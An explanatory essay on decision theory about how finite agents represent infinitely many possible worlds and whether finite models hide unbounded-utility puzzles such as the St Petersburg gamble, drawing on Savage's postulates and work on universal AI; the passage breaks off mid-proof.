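# How agents represent infinitely many possible worlds, and whether finite models miss unbounded-payoff problems

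## What does it mean for an agent to represent possible worlds?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. A model of such an agent must represent the ways the world might be, how likely each one is and what it would be worth. No person or machine can describe every possibility in full, and there may be infinitely many of them. Some models allow for infinitely many possibilities, and in some of these the payoffs grow without limit and the ordinary method for evaluating a risky choice gives no answer. One reply is that models of agents should be finite because real agents are, but a finite model may avoid the problem only because the problem cannot be stated in it.

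### States, acts and outcomes

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates most of the vocabulary. Someone going for a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Her two options are acts. The states are rain and no rain, which she can't control. An outcome is what she ends up with, and her utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she prefers. She gives rain a probability of 0.6.

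| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it guarantees 5, so on the standard theory she should take it. With n states the sum gets longer but works the same way:

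EU(A) = P(s₁) · U(A, s₁) + P(s₂) · U(A, s₂) + … + P(sₙ) · U(A, sₙ)

where P(s₁) is the probability of the first state and U(A, s₁) is the utility of what act A leads to in that state. In this form the calculation assumes that the act makes no difference to the probabilities of the states, which is safe enough for umbrellas and rain.

A state is a way the world might be, described as fully as the agent's model allows. Each state in the table therefore stands for many possibilities. "Rain" covers drizzle, thunderstorms, and rain under every arrangement of distant galaxies. The walker can ignore these differences because they don't matter to her. If she cared about thunder, she would need another column.

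Outcomes also need to be specified carefully. When someone's reasonable preferences seem to violate expected utility theory, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* advises first checking whether the outcomes include everything that matters to that person. For example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utilities can make the coin toss better than both. But she cares about fairness, so the outcome can include how a child came to get the treat. An outcome can therefore depend on the whole history that led to it, and this matters a good deal for how large payoffs can get.

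An act and the probabilities of the states together determine a gamble, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Leaving the umbrella behind is a gamble with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with nothing to carry. Some theorists work directly with gambles, without modeling the states explicitly.

Utilities must represent more than the order of the walker's preferences. Suppose her utilities were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. She can multiply all her utilities by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, without changing any decision. So a utility of 10 means nothing on its own, but it does matter whether her utilities have an upper bound, because a function with an upper bound still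 has one after these changes.

### Countable and uncountable sets

The umbrella example needs only two states, but someone who wants to know how many coin tosses it will take to get heads needs infinitely many, because the answer could be 1, 2, 3, and so on without end. Such a set is countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in an endless list where each has a numbered place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on infinity, Galileo noticed in 1638 that the square numbers pair off one to one with the whole numbers, even though only some whole numbers are squares. He concluded that "equal" and "greater" do not apply to infinite collections. Georg Cantor later disagreed and made one-to-one pairing the test of whether two sets have the same size.

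By that test, some infinite sets are larger than others. The points on a line between 0 and 1 form an uncountable set, so any endless list of them leaves some out. An idealised dart thrown at the line could land on any of these points. The set of infinite sequences of heads and tails is uncountable too.

Probability works in both settings, but differently. For the coin, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, meaning that the running total gets arbitrarily close to 1. For the dart, each point typically has probability 0, and only stretches of the line have positive probability. However large the set of states, at most countably many of them can have positive probability.

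Other endless sums, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, have running totals that eventually pass every finite number. Mathematicians often write that such a sum equals ∞, and they can extend the number line to include ∞, with rules such as ∞ + 1 = ∞ (∞ − ∞ has no value). An expected utility of ∞ may mean only that the running total grows past every finite number, even if nobody could receive an infinite payoff.

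### Four ways for a model to be finite

Someone who calls a model of an agent finite might mean that it has finitely many states, that every gamble in it gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, that the agent has a finite memory, or that the payoffs are limited in size. A small model can have large payoffs, but people easily confuse these meanings and assume that it can't.

A decision table can contain an infinite payoff even if it has only two states. In Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, the states are that God exists and that God does not. If every outcome has a finite utility, a table with finitely many states and acts has a largest entry, but the number of cells doesn't limit how large that entry can be. In models where "state" means the present condition of a system, payoffs can have no upper bound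 even with finitely many states, because they can depend on the system's history. A coin has two such states, heads and tails, but a payoff that doubles with every tail in the history can exceed any finite number.

We also can't tell whether an agent's possible payoffs are bounded by counting the outcomes in each gamble. For every positive integer n, there is a gamble that pays 2^n with probability 2^-n and otherwise pays nothing. Each of these gambles has only two outcomes, so an agent who considers only two-outcome gambles can still face payoffs with no upper limit.

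The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a version of the coin game in which a central bank issues a blank cheque and the player fills in the amount after the coin has landed. If a clerk fills in the amount instead, the player needs only one bit of memory, to record whether heads has come up yet, even though the amount still doubles with each tail.

Having infinitely many states also doesn't make payoffs unbounded. If a dart pays 1 for landing in the left half of the line and 0 for landing in the right half, there are uncountably many states, but no payoff is above 1.

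### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers. It is unbounded if every outcome has a finite value but the values have no upper limit or no lower limit. Infinite utility is a separate assumption that at least one outcome has an infinite value.

Suppose an agent cares only about how many days she will spend in Heaven. If she values n days at n, her utility is unbounded, although no number of days has infinite value. Her utility would be bounded if she instead valued n days at 1 − 2^-n, and she would still always want another day. Eternity in Heaven would have infinite utility for her if it were also possible and she preferred even the slightest chance of it to any finite number of days.

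Infinite value can arise with only three possible outcomes, without an endless series of ever better ones. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes someone who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home, and who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. She always picks the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. No assignment of ordinary numbers to the three outcomes can represent her preferences.

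Classical decision theory rules such people out with an axiom of continuity. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain the axiom with a dial that sets the probability, from 1 down to 0, of getting the best of three things instead of the worst. Continuity requires that at some setting the agent is indifferent between this gamble and the middle option. If the three things are salvation, one dollar and nothing, and salvation has infinite utility, the agent prefers the gamble at every positive setting and the dollar at zero. No setting makes the agent indifferent, so continuity fails.

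Sources disagree about whether continuity also rules out unbounded utility. Hájek and Jackson hold that the axiom is consistent with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox claims that the classic axioms force utility to be bounded, because no object can have infinite value. That doesn't follow, since the agent who values n days at n assigns nothing an infinite value, yet her utility has no upper bound. The argument would work if she also had to rank gambles over infinitely many outcomes, because some of those would have infinite expected utility. Whether utility must be bounded therefore depends largely on which gambles a set of axioms covers, and the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 cover more than most.

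### The St Petersburg gamble

The best-known gamble of this sort began as a question about dice that Nicolaus Bernoulli sent to a fellow mathematician in 1713. Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The gamble is named after the St Petersburg journal in which Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player receives 2^k units of utility.

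| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |
| k | 2^-k | 2^k | 1 | k |

Each payoff is twice the one before and half as likely, so every line contributes exactly 1 and the running total never stops growing. The expected utility has no finite value. Yet the player is certain to receive a finite amount, and has a three-quarters chance of receiving no more than 4. (An endless run of tails has probability 0, and would pay nothing.)

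Cramér thought the mistake was to value money in proportion to its amount. He wrote that a prize from the hundredth toss would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins. Capping the value of the prizes in this way makes the gamble's expected value finite. If the cap is 2^24, or about 16.8 million, the gamble is worth 25. He also suggested that utility might grow as the square root of the money, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm. Both functions make the original game worth a modest amount, but neither has an upper limit, so bigger prizes bring the problem back. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows this for the logarithm, using prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ dollars and so on. Their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each possible outcome again adds 1 to the expected utility. The same problem arises for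 any utility function with no upper limit, if large enough prizes are available. This is why the modern version states the payoffs in utility rather than money.

Russell and Isaacs argue that no possible outcome is worth exactly as much as the St Petersburg gamble, so the gamble isn't simply worth an infinite amount. A truncated version, which stops after n tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then, has finitely many outcomes and is worth exactly n. The full gamble is sure to pay at least as much and might pay more, so it is worth more than n, for every n. But suppose an agent owns something worth more to her than any finite amount. If she swapped it for the gamble, she would be certain to end up with a finite amount, which is worse. The gamble is therefore worth more than every finite payoff and less than anything worth more than all of them. This is a problem for attempts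 to repair the theory with new kinds of infinite number. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite*, for example, gives such gambles values from the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinities of different sizes. Those values may help an agent compare one infinite gamble with another, but on Russell and Isaacs's reasoning no sure outcome could have the value assigned to the St Petersburg gamble.

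### Solving a problem or failing to express it

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the gamble altogether, writing in 1983 that anyone who offers it is a liar "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". This objection largely works when the payoffs are money. Suppose the bank holds 2^40 dollars, a little over a trillion, and hands over everything it has if it owes more. The game is then worth 41 dollars to a player who values every dollar equally, and doubling the bank's holdings would add only one dollar to that.

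But the result depends on how fast the payoffs grow. If they are 4^k instead of 2^k, the game is worth 2,046 when it stops after 10 tosses and about 2.2 trillion when it stops after 40. Most of the value comes from the last few tosses before the cutoff, so the choice of cutoff largely determines the answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the paradox also includes several direct replies to Jeffrey. The bank needs no money until the coin has landed, and what it then owes is finite. Jeffrey expected inflation to reduce the value of very large cheques, but the prizes could be days in Heaven, and it is unclear why those should be worth less and less. The most damaging reply comes from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, who call the paradox contagious. If an agent gives any positive probability to the bank keeping its promise, the offer has infinite expected utility, because a positive fraction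 of ∞ is still ∞. To avoid this, Jeffrey would need to give that possibility a probability of exactly zero. An agent with a finite model in effect does this without having judged the matter, because it cannot represent a bank with unlimited funds.

When a puzzle disappears in a finite model, the model may have solved it or may only be unable to express it, and which of these is true seems to vary from case to case. In the two-envelope puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and the player picks one at random. If her envelope holds x, the other holds either 2x or half of x, apparently with equal probability, for an average of 1.25x. So she should switch, and after switching she could reason the same way and switch back. A finite model reveals a mistake in this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* points out that the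 other envelope cannot hold half of the smallest coin, or twice an amount that is more than half of all the money in the world. The two possibilities are therefore not equally likely for every x. A version of the puzzle survives, but only when the expected contents of the envelopes are infinite.

Pascal's Wager, by contrast, can be stated with finite payoffs. Hájek and Jackson note that the argument has a finite audience, so there is a smallest positive probability that anyone in it gives to God's existence. A large enough finite reward will outweigh everything else even at that probability. The decision table then has two states and no infinite entries, continuity holds, and the argument still works for everyone who gives God's existence any chance. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous finite reward, has the same structure.

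## How can a finite agent represent infinitely many worlds?

An agent who takes the St Petersburg gamble at face value has to represent infinitely many tosses on which heads might first appear, using a finite brain or computer. She can't store a separate entry for each toss, but she can store a rule for working out any entry when she needs it. The crudest rules group many worlds together and ignore the differences between them. Others keep every difference and describe the infinite set with a short formula or program.

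### Grouping worlds into coarse states

A partition divides the possible worlds into cells so that every world belongs to exactly one cell. The columns of the umbrella table, "rain" and "no rain", are two such cells. The agent stores one probability and one utility for each cell.

If every world in a cell has the same utility, the partition loses nothing. Otherwise the right number for the cell is the average utility of its worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1 and pays its distance from the left end. An agent could divide the line into ten equal cells and value them at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. These values average to 0.5, the correct expected utility of the throw. But to value a bet that the dart lands beyond 0.73, she would have to split the cell between 0.7 and 0.8.

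A partition doesn't make the St Petersburg gamble finite by itself. Suppose the agent has one cell for the first heads landing on each of the first ten tosses, and an eleventh cell for "heads comes later". The eleventh cell has a probability of 1/1,024. Its payoff is 2^11 with probability 1/2, 2^12 with probability 1/4, and so on, so each possibility adds 1,024 to the cell's average payoff, which is therefore infinite. The agent gets a finite answer only if she assigns that cell a finite value herself. If she assigns it 0, she gets the truncated gamble, worth 10, and if she assigns it 2,048, the gamble is worth 12.

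### A formula with one parameter

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the chance that the first heads comes on toss k is

P(k) = p(1 − p)^(k−1)

This is the geometric distribution. The single number p fixes the probability of every positive whole number, and p = 1/2 gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent can also describe utilities with a rule, such as one that pays 2^k if the first heads comes on toss k. The expected utility of this game is 2p/(2p − 1) when p is greater than 1/2. It is 6 when p = 0.6, 51 when p = 0.51 and 501 when p = 0.501. At p = 1/2 it is infinite. The agent's representation is equally small in all of these cases, so its size doesn't show whether the expected utility is finite.

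An agent may not know the probability p that a coin lands heads. If she starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she can represent her belief about uncountably many possible coins with two whole numbers, the counts of heads and tails she has seen. After h heads and t tails, her probability that the next toss lands heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

A formula like this covers only one family of possibilities. If a machine makes the coin alternate between heads and tails, no value of p describes the coin's behavior, and the agent's model omits the true state.

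### A program that lists hypotheses

An agent can cover far more possibilities if each hypothesis is a program. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that exchanges actions and perceptions with an environment. The environment is a function that takes all the actions so far and returns the next perception, and the agent assigns positive probability to every such function that a program can compute.

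If each world is described by a program, a finite agent can represent infinitely many of them. Programs are finite texts, so the agent can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give program i a weight of 2^-i. All the programs after the twentieth have a combined weight of less than one in a million. The agent only needs to store a short routine that generates the programs one at a time, for as long as it has time to run. The programs the routine hasn't reached have little weight, but they can still dominate an expected value if utility is unbounded, as de Blanc's main theorem shows.

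Some programs run forever without giving an answer, so the agent can't test them one at a time. In a proof, De Blanc handles the same difficulty by simulating a function on every input for every number of steps. For a list of programs, this means running program 1 for one step, then program 1 for two steps, program 2 for one step, program 1 for three steps, and so on through all the pairs. Any program that gives an answer does so after finitely many steps, so this method eventually finds it.

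The routine can't detect that a program will never answer. In one of de Blanc's examples, the hypotheses are only the programs that always answer, and the agent divides each weight by their total weight so the probabilities add up to 1. No program can compute that total, because its i-th binary digit is 1 exactly when program i always answers, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. The distribution is well defined, but the agent can't calculate it exactly.

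Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same obstacle for Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method, which mixes the forecasts of all predictors of a certain kind. A program can list these predictors, but it can't filter out the ones that stop predicting partway through. So they have to stay in the mixture, and someone has to decide what their missing probability means.

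### Probabilities on finite beginnings

A history that never ends is an infinite sequence of symbols, such as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, or one symbol for each combination of an action and a perception. If the alphabet is finite and has at least two symbols, there are uncountably many such sequences. Mathematicians call the set of these sequences Cantor space when they treat two sequences as close if they share a long initial segment.

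The cylinder set of a finite string is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with it. For example, the cylinder set of 01 contains every sequence that starts with tails and then heads, and it splits into the cylinder sets of 010 and 011. An agent only sees a finite string, so she can learn which cylinder set the actual sequence is in, but not which sequence it is.

She can represent her beliefs by giving each finite string a probability, meaning the probability that the history begins that way. The empty string gets 1. For any other string, her numbers have to be consistent:

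P(s) = P(s0) + P(s1)

where s0 is the string s followed by 0, and s1 is s followed by 1. If she thinks a history begins with 0 with probability 0.5, she can't also give 0.3 to each of 00 and 01. For a fair coin, the rule that every string of length n has probability 2^-n is consistent, and it takes one line to write down.

By Andrey Kolmogorov's extension theorem, consistent probabilities on finite strings determine exactly one probability measure on the infinite sequences. The measure covers the cylinder sets and every set built from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, so it assigns probabilities to events that no finite observation can settle. For the fair coin, the sequence with no heads lies in the cylinder sets of 0, 00, 000 and so on. Its probability is at most 2^-n for every n, so it must be 0. By the same argument, the probability that heads stop after any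 given toss is 0. There are countably many tosses, and countably many zeros add up to 0, so the probability that heads ever stop is 0 and the probability of infinitely many heads is 1.

The proof uses a method due to Constantin Carathéodory. It covers a set with countably many cylinder sets, adds up their probabilities, and defines the set's measure as the lowest total that such covers can approach. This measure must give each cylinder set its original probability, which would fail if infinitely many small cylinder sets could cover a large one with a lower total probability. With a finite alphabet this can't happen. If no finite number of the small sets covered the cylinder set of s, then no finite number would cover one of its halves, s0 or s1, and the same would be true of one half of that half, and so on. Choosing such a half each time gives an infinite sequence. Some small set in the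 cover must contain that sequence, and that one set covers every chosen half from some point on, which contradicts the fact that no finite number of the sets covers any of them. So finitely many of the small sets cover the original cylinder set, and the consistency condition guarantees that their probabilities add up to at least its probability.

For predictors that may stop, Wyeth and Hutter relax the condition to let P(s) exceed P(s0) + P(s1). In one of their examples, the empty string has probability 1 but the strings 0 and 1 have only 1/4 each, so half of the probability is missing. One interpretation is that the history has a one-half chance of ending before its first symbol. They prove that under this interpretation the numbers again determine a unique probability measure, now over both finite and infinite histories. They think it is just as natural to treat the missing half as ignorance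 about what comes next.

### Utility from upper and lower bounds

A utility function on infinite sequences raises another difficulty, because a calculation that finishes can read only finitely many symbols. De Blanc calls such a function computable if there are two programs that take a finite prefix of a sequence and return a lower and an upper bound on the utility of the whole sequence. Both bounds must converge to that utility as the prefix gets longer, though they may start at −∞ and +∞.

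Suppose that a sequence consists of bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and that

U = x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + … = Σ 2^-t · x_t

After n bits, setting all the remaining bits to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting them all to 1 gives the upper bound. The remaining terms can add at most 2^-n, so the bounds differ by 2^-n. The bounds for a sequence that begins 1011001011 are as follows.

| Bits read | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
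|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 1/16 |
| 7 | 0.6953 | 0.7031 | 1/128 |
| 10 | 0.6982 | 0.6992 | 1/1,024 |

Ten bits leave an error below 0.001, whatever the rest of the sequence contains. The agent can also bound expected utility. If the bits come from a fair coin, she can average the two bounds over all 1,024 strings of length ten to show that the expected utility lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The exact value is 0.5, so a finite table gives her a good estimate of an average over uncountably many worlds.

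### Why a computable utility is continuous

A utility function U on sequences is continuous if sequences that agree for long enough have utilities as close together as we like. More precisely, for every sequence x and every margin of error, there is some n such that every sequence that shares x's first n symbols has a utility within that margin of U(x).

Every utility function that is computable in de Blanc's sense has this property. For any sequence, the two bounds converge to the same number, so after some finite prefix they differ by less than a chosen margin, such as 0.001. Every other sequence with that prefix gets the same two bounds, because the programs have read only that prefix. The utilities of all these sequences therefore lie within 0.001 of each other.

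The argument applies to more than utilities. *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (Neumann and Pauly, 2016) describes a machine that reads an infinite input and writes an infinite output, one symbol at a time, without erasing. What it has written at any moment depends only on the part of the input it has read, so every function it computes is continuous. *Complete Multi-Representations of Sets in a Computable Measure Space* (2010) credits this result to Grzegorczyk. A continuous function need not be computable, however. For example, a utility function that gives every sequence the same uncomputable number is continuous, but no program can compute it.

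Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what goes wrong without continuity. An agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and the first time she chooses 1, at step t, she receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. She receives nothing at any other time. Waiting one more step always improves the reward, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. The utility function is discontinuous at the sequence of endless zeros because, however many zeros the agent has already chosen, she could still end up with 0 or with almost 1. Her payoffs never exceed 1, so the problem arises even when utility is bounded.

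If the alphabet is finite and the utility function is continuous, the argument about covers shows that the same depth n works for every sequence, so the agent can estimate any sequence's utility to within 0.001 from its first n symbols. For the sum above, n is 10. Because there are only finitely many strings of length n, the agent can find a nearly best sequence by checking them all, and the utility function must be bounded.

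Programs can use this even when they aren't told the depth. *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (Mathematics and Computation, 2007) presents several versions of a program, the first by Ulrich Berger, that takes a yes-or-no question about infinite binary sequences and searches all of them for one where the answer is yes. Some procedure must always be able to answer the question after reading finitely many bits. The program checks whether any solution begins with 0, chooses 0 if so and 1 if not, then does the same for the next bit. On a laptop, one version took 0.87 seconds to confirm that two differently written functions agree on every infinite sequence. A faster version took less than a hundredth of a second to distinguish a function that reads the bit at position 2^300 from one that reads the bit at position 2^400, because it computes only the bits that the functions use.

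Escardó (2008), in *Exhaustible Sets in Higher-Type Computation*, calls a set searchable if an algorithm can take any continuous yes-or-no question about its elements and either find an element for which the answer is yes or report that there is none. The whole numbers are not searchable, even though there are only countably many of them. A program that could check any property for every whole number could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do.

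### More sequences than programs

There are only countably many programs, so most infinite sequences have no program that prints them. If a fair coin is tossed forever, each sequence has probability 0, and so does any countable set of sequences. The tosses will therefore almost certainly follow a sequence that no program can generate. There is also no program that computes most probability measures or utility functions on these sequences.

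An agent can still have beliefs about those sequences. The rule for the fair coin gives a probability to every finite beginning of every sequence, including sequences that no program can print. The bounds for the sum above also hold for any bits. The agent needs a program for the rule, but not for each world the rule covers. Her representation falls short only when the belief or utility function she would need is itself uncomputable.

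### What a limited memory can distinguish

A memory of m bits has at most 2^m states, so at any one time an agent can use it to distinguish at most 2^m classes of possible histories. An agent with ten bits can distinguish at most 1,024 classes. There are 2,048 binary histories of length eleven, so at least two of them must leave her memory in the same state.

Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study machines that keep one of K labels after each observation, which takes log₂ K bits, rounded up. If two histories of the same length have the same label, they will also have matching labels whenever the same observations follow both, so the machine can't recover the difference between them, even if it later matters.

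For this reason, a quantity that takes little memory to store can take much more to keep up to date. The number of 1s among the last 1,000 bits fits into ten bits of memory. But each new observation pushes the oldest bit out of the window, and the updated count depends on whether that bit was a 1. If two different windows are both followed by zeros, the old bits drop out one at a time, and eventually the two counts differ. A machine that always has the exact count must therefore give a different label to each of the 2^1000 possible windows, which takes 1,000 bits.

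Beliefs can need even more memory than this, because they can vary continuously. In Feng and Meng's example, an alarm depends on a hidden condition of the equipment. The alarm sounds at each step with probability 0.1 in the good condition and 0.9 in the bad one. The condition changes between steps with probability 0.2. There are only two hidden conditions, but the observer's probability that the equipment is in the bad one could be any number from 0 to 1. If she starts at 0.5 and updates by Bayes' rule, her probability that the equipment will be in the bad condition at the next step changes as follows.

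| Observations so far | Probability of the bad condition at the next step |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| alarm | 0.74 |
| no alarm | 0.26 |
| alarm, alarm | 0.777 |
| alarm, no alarm | 0.344 |
| no alarm, alarm | 0.656 |
| no alarm, no alarm | 0.223 |

No two histories lead to the same probability. The probability is always above 0.6 after an alarm and below 0.4 after a step without one, so it determines the latest observation. Running the update backward with that observation gives the previous probability, and repeating this recovers the whole history. Storing an exact belief after n observations therefore takes at least n bits.

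*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) shows that this is usual for processes with hidden states. In one example, the possible beliefs about two hidden states form a Cantor set, which is what remains of a line segment after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The set is uncountable, so no finite memory can distinguish all of its members.

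A rounded belief needs much less memory. In the alarm example, Feng and Meng's formula implies that ten bits are enough to estimate the probability of any future event to within about 1 percent of its true value, however far ahead it is. Thirteen bits reduce the error to about 0.1 percent. Rounding errors don't build up, because each new observation and each possible change of condition makes the old belief matter less. Measured in log odds, at most 60 percent of the error remains after each step.

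Simulating the future is more demanding than answering questions about it. A machine that generates T observations one at a time and feeds each one back into its memory uses its rounded belief at every step, so the errors add up. Feng and Meng show that for processes like the alarm, the number of bits needed to keep the total error below ε grows like log(T/ε). The number of bits no longer depends on T if the machine can pick a hidden condition at random once and simulate the equipment itself from there.

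### What the rule describes and what the memory holds

Feng and Meng count as memory only the label that a machine keeps from one observation to the next. The probabilities of the process and the updating rules are part of the machine's description. An agent's model of the world is mostly description in this sense. The ten-bit alarm machine has rules that cover every infinite sequence of alarms, but at any moment it is in one of at most 1,024 states.

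The memory limit restricts how an agent's choices can depend on the past. With m bits, she can't follow a plan that calls for a different action after each of more than 2^m histories of the same length, unless something outside her, such as a notebook, records the history.

Finite memory doesn't restrict the payoffs in the same way, because a payoff can depend on a count kept by someone else, such as the clerk with the blank cheque. Even if the agent counts the St Petersburg tosses herself and stops when her counter is full, she can reach toss 1,023 with a ten-bit counter, and the prize there is 2^1023.

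## Does an infinite set of states force utility to be bounded?

A finite agent can use a short rule to describe infinitely many states and payoffs that grow without limit. Whether she can also have consistent preferences depends mainly on which gambles she has to rank. If every gamble has finitely many outcomes, her utility can be unbounded even when there are infinitely many states. But if she has to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, Savage's axioms imply that her utility is bounded.

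### Gambles with finitely many outcomes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known axioms for ranking gambles in 1944. Their theory takes probabilities as given, and modern versions have four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two gambles, possibly as equal. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10 percent chance of A to a 10 percent chance of B when the other 90 percent leads to the same thing in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage. Continuity is the axiom that Hájek and Jackson explain with a dial. An agent satisfies all four exactly when she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

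The agent who values n days in Heaven at n can satisfy the axioms. A gamble with finitely many outcomes has a largest payoff, so its expected utility is finite. Her preferences are also continuous. If the best, middle and worst outcomes are worth 1,000,000, 1 and 0, she is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble that gives a one-in-a-million chance of the best and otherwise the worst. If the best outcome were better, the probability that makes her indifferent would be lower, but still above zero.

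If a coin toss decides which of two such gambles she plays, the combined gamble still has finitely many outcomes. The same is true of any finite mixture of these gambles, but a countably infinite mixture can have infinitely many outcomes. For example, the St Petersburg gamble mixes 2 days, 4 days, 8 days and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Suppose the agent has to rank every countable mixture, the four axioms apply to all of them, and improving some of a gamble's outcomes never makes the gamble worse. Then, for every n, the St Petersburg gamble is at least as good as the version that stops after n tosses, which is worth n. So a one-in-a-million chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble, and otherwise nothing, is at least as good as the same chance of playing the version that stops after two million tosses. That chance is worth 2, so she prefers the one-in-a-million chance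 of the St Petersburg gamble to one day in Heaven. The same holds for every positive probability, because a later cutoff makes up for a smaller chance. At probability zero she prefers the day. No probability makes her indifferent, so continuity fails.

The argument needs the assumption about improving outcomes. The four axioms alone would let her value the St Petersburg gamble at 5, for example. But the first ten tosses contribute 10 to its value, so the later tosses would have to contribute −5. She reaches them with probability 1/1,024, so she would have to value reaching them at −5,120, even though the smallest prize left is 2,048 days.

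### Savage's postulates

Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences between acts, where an act is any function from states to outcomes. The agent could never perform most of these acts, but according to *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017), Savage thought it reasonable to assume that a rational agent could compare any two of them. His seven postulates are roughly as follows.

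| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. |
| P2 | Her ranking of two acts depends only on the states where they differ. |
| P3 | If she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it given any event that she doesn't treat as impossible. |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes. |
| P5 | There are two outcomes such that she prefers one to the other. |
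| P6 | If she prefers f to g, then for any outcome x she can divide the states into finitely many events such that changing f or g to x on any one of them leaves her preference the same. |
| P7 | If f is at least as good as every outcome that g can produce, then f is at least as good as g. The same holds for "at least as bad", and when she considers only the states in some event. |

P6 rules out a finite set of states. Suppose the agent prefers a dollar to nothing and gives some state s positive probability. She then prefers a bet that pays a dollar only in s to getting nothing. By P6, she can divide the states into finitely many events such that a dollar on any one of them is still worse than the bet. But one of these events contains s, and a dollar throughout that event is at least as good as a dollar in s alone. This contradiction shows that every state must have probability 0. If there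 were only finitely many states, their probabilities would add to 0 instead of 1.

A model with an endless series of fair coin tosses meets this requirement, because the first n tosses divide the infinite sequences into 2^n equally likely events. Savage intended his theory for "small worlds", simplified models of a particular decision, but P6 requires even a small world to have infinitely many states. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* treats most of the postulates as principles of pure rationality but calls P6 a "very substantive structure axiom". Someone may violate P6 only because their model has too few states.

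P6 also rules out infinite utility. If an outcome were infinitely good, making it the result of the worse act in any event with positive probability would reverse the agent's preference. P6 doesn't rule out unbounded utility, because however large a finite payoff is, the agent can divide the states into events so unlikely that getting the payoff in any one of them wouldn't reverse her preference.

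*On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage first proved that P1 to P6 guarantee a utility function for acts with finitely many outcomes. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that P7 adds something only when an act has infinitely many outcomes. An agent who ranks only finite-outcome acts by expected utility can therefore satisfy all seven postulates with an unbounded utility function and infinitely many states.

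Savage's P7 implies that an act better than every outcome of g is at least as good as g. The St Petersburg gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, so P7 implies only that the gamble is at least as good as itself, which is true. If P7 said "strictly better" instead, the gamble would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. To get a contradiction from Savage's version, we need to compare two different acts.

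### How the postulates imply a bound

Savage didn't foresee that his postulates force utility to be bounded. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) credits the discovery to Peter Fishburn and Savage. Fishburn's 1970 book *Utility Theory for Decision Making* contains a proof, and Savage mentioned the result in a footnote to the 1972 edition of his own book.

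The proof assumes that utility has no upper limit and builds two St Petersburg acts. Choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each better than the last, with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8, …. Let G be the act that yields x_k if a coin first lands heads on toss k. Let G⁺ be the same act, except that it yields x₂ instead of x₁ if the first toss lands heads.

| Step | What supplies it |
|---|---|
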